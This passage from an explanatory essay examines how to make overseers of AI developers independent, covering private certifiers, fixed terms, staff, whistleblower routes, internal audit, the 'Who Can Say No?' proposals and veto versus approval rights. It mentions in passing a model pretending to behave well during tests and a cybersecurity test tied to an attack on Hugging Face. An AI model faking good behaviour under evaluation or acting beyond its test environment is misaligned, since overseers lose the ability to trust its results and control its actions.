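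Ball's argument is mainly about expertise and speed. Private organisations can pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their standards without waiting for a legislature. Several of them could try different methods, and the government would only have to judge the overseers, which is easier than judging every model. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already proposed a similar market for regulators in 2019. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would also have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and its early version gave certified developers a defence in some injury cases.

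One objection is that developers will choose lenient overseers. An overseer that demanded long delays would lose customers to one that didn't. Banks before 2008 had a similar choice, since they could take their mortgage securities to whichever credit rating agency offered the best grade. Ball answers that a negligent overseer could lose its licence. If its certificates then lost their value, developers would have a reason to avoid overseers with a bad reputation.

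That works only if the government notices the negligence and is willing to punish it. Officials would probably need surprise re-tests like Gujarat's to find out which overseers were careless. Punishing them could also be difficult. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, large companies had only four big audit firms left to choose from, and prosecutors later hesitated to put another out of business. With perhaps half a dozen major AI developers, there might be only two or three private overseers, and closing one could suddenly leave several developers without a certificate.

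The protection from lawsuits would also weaken one of the few reasons a profit-minded board has to worry about the public. In the earlier example, an overseer who counted only the developer's 5% share of the harm delayed a release when the chance of disaster was above 10%. If a certificate cut that share to 1%, she would delay only when the chance was above 50%. Ball would withhold the protection from reckless or deceitful developers, which should prevent the worst abuses, but the private overseer would still have to be strict enough to make up for the board's weaker incentive.

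## Which designs make overseers more independent?

Outside evaluators can inform a decision about an AI model, but the company's own board, committee or managers usually make the decision. Most proposals for more independent oversight therefore try to change how boards and committees work. Almost no AI developers have used these designs for long, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

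### Appointment and removal outside management's reach

An overseer may hesitate to oppose a chief executive who chose her or can easily remove her. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, avoids both problems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints and removes its members, and a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds it, so an accounting firm can't choose its inspectors or cut their budget.

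This design has better evidence behind it than most of the others. Auditors in Gujarat filed far fewer false reports when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. American boards also became more willing to dismiss chief executives who performed poorly after the stock exchanges barred managers from nominating committees.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and only while it holds a special class of stock. The Foundation's board, which includes Sam Altman, can give up that stock. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, which would give him time to object. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a stock-market listing, which could come in 2027 according to *OpenAI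 adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

Managers often know which candidates understand the technology, and that knowledge is lost if managers are kept out of appointments. An outside appointer may also have aims other than safety. If California's attorney general, an elected politician, filled a seat on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), he might prefer a candidate who was popular with voters to one who could understand a safety report.

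Managers can also influence appointments they don't make. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) consult the company about new members.

### Fixed terms

A fixed term can protect an overseer from early dismissal. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose an independent body to judge how well AI developers answer questions about who controls their systems. Its members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one early.

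Who decides on renewal may matter more than how long a term lasts. The LTBT's trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect each other, so a manager can't get rid of a critic by waiting for her term to end. If the chief executive had a say in renewals, even a three-year term would give an overseer little protection in her last year. A long, non-renewable term would avoid this problem.

Staggered terms make it harder to replace a whole body at once. If five members serve for five years each and one seat comes up every year, a hostile appointer needs three years to replace a majority. The accounting board also has staggered five-year terms, but in December 2017 the SEC, then under Jay Clayton, named replacements for all five members on the same day. This was possible partly because some members were still serving after their terms had expired.

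The best-known evidence on insulated officials comes from central banks. Economists who compared rich countries in the early 1990s found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, and some of their measures of independence included how long governors served. But countries where voters especially disliked inflation may also have been more willing to make their central banks independent.

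Fixed terms protect lazy and mistaken overseers as well as brave ones. Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly, so someone well qualified to judge the models of 2023 might have struggled with those of 2026.

### Separate boards in place of overlapping ones

A director who sits on the boards of both OpenAI and its Foundation has to oversee decisions she helped make. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zico Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally asked for two delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's view.

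Three of the SSC's five members appear to sit on the company's board as well as the Foundation's. OpenAI could make the committee more separate from the company by having one of the three leave the company's board, which would give a majority to members who sit only on the Foundation's board.

Foundations control several large Danish companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes at the drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how much to change the board, and the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair then became the company's chair.

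The Danish foundation clearly had real authority over the company, and the dispute shows that a largely separate owner can overrule a board. But the dispute followed disappointing sales of weight-loss drugs, so it is little evidence of whether such an owner would do the same for safety. The foundation's chair also chaired the company's board, which created the kind of overlap that OpenAI has.

Members of a separate board usually know less about the company than directors who serve on both boards, who regularly see its papers and talk to its managers. In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers also tell friendly directors more than strict ones. The SSC's chair can attend meetings of the company's board as an observer, which reduces this disadvantage, but managers could weaken that right by settling the difficult questions before the meeting.

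OpenAI has chosen a milder remedy for directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company it oversees. Its agreement with the California Attorney General requires them to take annual training on what they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so the company helps teach the Foundation's directors when to put the Foundation first.

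### A safety-only mandate for a short list of decisions

Directors who could consider only safety would be badly placed to decide on hiring, contracts and funding. A safety-only mandate could instead cover a few dangerous decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a list of decisions that a supervisor would have the power to stop: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

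A list like this would be clearer than OpenAI's mission-only rule, which covers "safety and security issues" in general, and would also cover some decisions made during testing.

Drug trials already use overseers with a narrow job. An independent committee reviews the results while a trial is running, before the company sees them, and advises stopping if patients are in danger. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended that Pfizer stop the trial. Pfizer did so almost immediately and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

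That committee could only make a recommendation, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to defend ignoring the deaths. An AI safety committee would rarely have evidence this clear, because nobody can run a controlled trial to measure whether releasing a new model leads to more disasters.

A safety-only overseer might also block nearly everything unless her mandate set a maximum acceptable risk. Managers could keep a decision off the list by keeping a training run just below the limit or by releasing a much stronger model as an update to an old one. Someone other than management therefore has to decide whether a case belongs on the list.

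### Staff, lawyers and a budget

Part-time directors can't check a long safety report by themselves. Audit committees of companies listed in the US have a similar problem, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets them hire their own lawyers and other advisers and requires the company to pay.

The OpenAI Foundation has an even stronger right. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the final say on which people and resources the company must provide free of charge. The Foundation doesn't seem to have used this right for oversight.

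OpenAI's managers therefore couldn't simply refuse if the SSC wanted ten investigators and the Foundation's board supported the request. If the committee still has no staff, the most likely reason is that the board hasn't asked for any. In September, Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the Foundation had no chief executive and asked whether the board had its own lawyers.

Borrowing employees from the company would be a poor substitute for hiring investigators, because a borrowed engineer would expect to return to her old job, perhaps under a manager whose work she had just criticised. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer NASA's approach, in which a separate team checks any software that could endanger astronauts' lives. That team is independent in its technical work, management and budget.

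Giving the overseer a small staff would cost a developer little money, but more people would see its secrets, and its engineers would spend time answering questions. Managers could weaken the staff by delaying their access or by offering them jobs with valuable shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a gap between working for the overseer and working for the developer. This would discourage staff from pleasing a future employer, but it would also deter some good candidates.

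### A protected route for employees

Overseers also need to hear from employees who disagree with their managers. Toyota's factories have a cord any worker can pull to stop the production line, and offshore oil rigs in the United States must let workers stop dangerous work. An AI developer could similarly let any engineer take a concern straight to its safety committee and forbid managers from punishing engineers who do.

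Employees have good reason to fear punishment. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied more than 200 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Some may have been poor employees anyway, but few people would report a problem if they expected those odds.

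California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger from AI if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A product engineer without those duties might have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct.

Managers can also get round legal protection easily. A manager can say he dismissed someone for leaking or for poor work, and it may take years to prove otherwise. OpenAI's exit paperwork allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after journalists reported them.

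A safety committee could accept complaints from employees without telling managers who made them, though in a team of six the managers might easily guess. The committee would also need staff to separate serious concerns from mistaken warnings and personal grudges.

### Someone outside the company who can sue

Overseers may also take their job more seriously if someone can sue them for neglecting it. OpenAI and California's attorney general agreed to resolve disputes about their memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court. But they are its only parties, so outsiders who thought the SSC had stopped doing its job probably couldn't sue under the memorandum.

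The attorneys general need information and expertise to use their powers. The Delaware Department of Justice gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major transactions and changes that OpenAI must notify him about. He would have to find another way to pay for an expert investigation of a worrying safety test result.

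The US Clean Water Act offers a broader model. It lets people affected by pollution sue the polluter if the government hasn't acted, and recover their legal costs if they win. Many of these lawsuits succeed because factories must regularly report what they discharge, and plaintiffs can use those reports to prove violations. A right to sue AI developers would be much weaker without similar reports.

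A competitor could misuse such a right to damage a developer or learn its secrets. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting outsiders ask a court only for documents or an order that the committee do its job, not for money. Even then, a lawsuit would usually take too long to stop a particular release. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024 and didn't get a verdict until May 2026.

In 2025 Delaware lawmakers made it harder to hold directors to account by narrowing the range of company records that stockholders can inspect. The stockholder who sued Blue Bell's directors over contaminated ice cream built his case on such records.

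### Schuett's case for internal audit

An internal audit team could combine several of these designs. Its members work for the company but report to the board instead of senior managers, and they check whether the company's risk management works. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers of the most advanced AI should have such a team.

His argument uses a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell products manage the risks those products create. Risk specialists help them and challenge their decisions, while internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs well. A chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe enough to release, and the head of internal audit would then say how far to trust the method behind that conclusion.

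At an AI developer, auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody has tested for, or check whether laboratory results predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. They could sit in when engineers discuss the results, since engineers who want to release a model may explain away bad results. Auditors with enough technical skill could also check whether a model was only pretending to behave well during tests.

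Schuett also wanted auditors to check whether developers keep their safety promises. A pause in development can be extremely expensive, so the people responsible have a strong incentive to decide that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company had merely filled in the right forms.

Internal auditors could also receive complaints from employees. An engineer who thinks her boss is ignoring a model's dangers may not trust anyone under his control, but telling a journalist could reveal information that helps criminals. An auditor could take her concern to the board without making it public.

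Schuett thought it was hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed what happened at OpenAI in 2023. An auditor who reported to the board might at least have given the directors better evidence by checking Ilya Sutskever's claims about a safety review before they acted.

Research in other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies mostly show correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to set up good audit teams. European banking rules and the New York Stock Exchange both require internal audit. Nasdaq, the exchange Anthropic chose for its listing, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Anthropic may have internal auditors anyway, but an ordinary audit team concentrates on finance and would need new skills to examine AI safety.

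Schuett conceded that internal audit slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thought auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months more. He argued that the delay could have been in OpenAI's interest, because a rushed release can also hurt the developer.

A more serious limit is that senior managers may capture the auditors. Managers can influence auditors informally even if the auditors formally answer to the board. Schuett called staying independent a constant challenge. His third concern was that the results depend on the individual auditors, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He therefore wanted outside auditors as well, and thought the law might eventually have to require internal audit.

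His account of AI developers dates from 2024, when none seemed to have an internal audit team. OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their safety committees and let in outside evaluators. These changes make internal audit more useful, because a committee that can stop a release needs someone to tell it whether the safety report is reliable.

### *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think that people give up control of AI one delegation at a time. They think real control requires someone who can notice a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop it and reverse it, and who has something to lose by doing nothing. They say that theory doesn't prove their proposals would work. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if developers adopt the proposals.

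Under one proposal, developers would say who inside the company can stop a dangerous decision, who checks from outside, and what happens when AI improves faster than anyone can check it. Each answer would name a person, a date and a number that others can measure. Developers would also describe a time when someone used or tested the power to stop a decision, or admit that nobody has.

A developer could start by publishing three things without waiting for its competitors or a new law. One is a governance map showing who can stop each kind of dangerous action, who can override that person, and which body must hear about the override. OpenAI would have to name whoever could have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic would show whether its board's safety committee can block a release by itself.

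A map might still describe only formal authority. For example, it could list a safety officer who has the right to stop a release but would never dare to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also ask whether anyone has used or tested the power.

The second publication would be a summary of a decision register. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the register would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that omitted objectors' names but named any manager who overrode a warning.

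The register would cover many decisions made before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. At OpenAI, for example, it would have shown who decided in June 2026 that a suspicious cybersecurity test could continue, and whether anyone disagreed.

Naming people can make them too cautious. A surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients, and a manager might choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge decisions by the evidence available at the time instead of by how they turned out. Managers could still undermine the register by recording objections only after making the decision, when the objections could no longer affect it.

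The developer would also publish a time to build and a time to check for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

Suppose a developer builds a new model every two months and its only review team needs three months to review each one. In a year, the developer would build six models and the team would review four. The developer would be training new models before anyone had finished reviewing the old ones, a problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt".

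The two numbers don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want each developer to publish a rule saying which checks it must finish before the next major step. Until an independent supervisor exists, the developer would record its own times, so it could start counting building time late or make the review very narrow.

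These publications would reveal less to competitors than technical details would. They would also give outsiders some of the verifiable evidence Christiano thinks they should use to judge OpenAI. But they would work mainly by embarrassing companies that answered badly. xAI gave up its public benefit status without telling anyone, so some developers might ignore the questions unless customers and investors insisted on answers.

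Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication is only a start. They would follow it with contracts that place a supervisor inside each developer, paid from a shared fund and able to stop a few listed actions. A developer facing a costly stop could still leave the arrangement or move its work abroad, so they think the system would eventually need laws.

Overseers may not use even a strong legal power. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years. The regulator never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

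### A veto compared with a required approval

If a committee has only a veto, a release goes ahead unless the committee blocks it. Requiring the committee's approval instead holds the release until the committee agrees, a difference that matters most when the committee knows little.

Suppose, for illustration, that a committee learns of the danger in half of unsafe releases and acts on 60% of those. With a veto, it stops 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of unsafe releases. If releases instead need the committee's approval, and it withholds approval whenever it is uninformed, it also stops the 50% it knows nothing about, for a total of 80%.

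Requiring approval also delays safe releases until the committee has information about them. Suppose 10 of every 100 planned releases are unsafe, and the committee is uninformed about half of the unsafe releases and half of the safe ones. Requiring approval would then stop five more unsafe releases than a veto would, but it would also delay 45 safe ones. That could be worthwhile if each delay lasted a week, but much less so if each lasted six months.

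Some of the benefit is also temporary, because requiring approval gives the committee time to find out about a danger but doesn't make it more willing to act. If the committee eventually learned about every danger but acted on only 60% of them, it would still approve 40% of the unsafe releases.

| | Unsafe releases stopped by a veto | Unsafe releases stopped at first by required approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
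| Learns of 50% of dangers, acts on 60% of those | 30% | 80% |
| Learns of 90% of dangers, acts on 60% of those | 54% | 64% |
| Learns of 50% of dangers, acts on 90% of those | 45% | 95% |

When a release requires a committee's approval, a better-informed committee stops fewer unsafe releases at first, because it sometimes approves a model it knows to be dangerous when a less-informed committee would still be waiting for information. But it also delays far fewer safe models. Staff and investigators mainly help a committee learn of dangers, while secure terms and freedom from management make it more likely to act on them, and a committee that can withhold approval needs both.

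In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised the SSC a contract with "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't disclosed anything about that contract. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed models, which suggests the committee sometimes withholds approval until it knows more.

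Managers could weaken a required approval by asking for it the night before a launch, when a refusal would be most embarrassing. They could also turn the approval back into a veto by writing a contract under which the committee counts as approving unless it objects within, say, five days.

### Which overseers have which features

The SSC has more direct power over releases than the LTBT, but the LTBT is more separate from the company's board. Neither has all the features these proposals call for.

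| Feature | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Ordinary board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment outside management's reach | Partly: the Foundation's board includes Altman | Partly: trustees choose successors but consult the company | Partly: independent directors often choose the nominees |
| Removal outside management's reach | Partly: depends on the Foundation's board | Partly: the founders can dissolve the trust with stockholders' support | Partly: not if a founder controls the votes |
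| Fixed terms of several years | None disclosed | No: one year | Usually no |
| Separate from the company's board | Partly: apparently two of five members | Yes | No |
| Safety-only mandate | No: the mission | No: profit and public benefit | No: mainly stockholder value |
| Own staff, lawyers and budget | Has a right to resources, but no known oversight staff | Can request resources | Partly: the audit committee can hire advisers |
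| Protected route for employees | Some access to staff, but protection unclear | None disclosed | Partly: mainly for complaints about accounting |
| Approval needed for releases | Yes, on paper | No | Only if the board requires it |
| Outsiders can sue | State attorneys general | No: only the company and some stockholders | No: only stockholders |

Even an overseer with every feature in the table couldn't stop employees from leaving for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. She also couldn't stop a competitor from releasing a model as dangerous as one she had blocked.

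She would still need the developer's help to understand its models, and many of the people she might hire would have worked for a developer or hope to. Even with honest help, she could approve a dangerous model because nobody yet knew how to test for the danger. If she became careless or too friendly with management, someone else would have to notice, so she would need an overseer too. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "there is no last checker, only the next one," and admit that they can't solve this problem.
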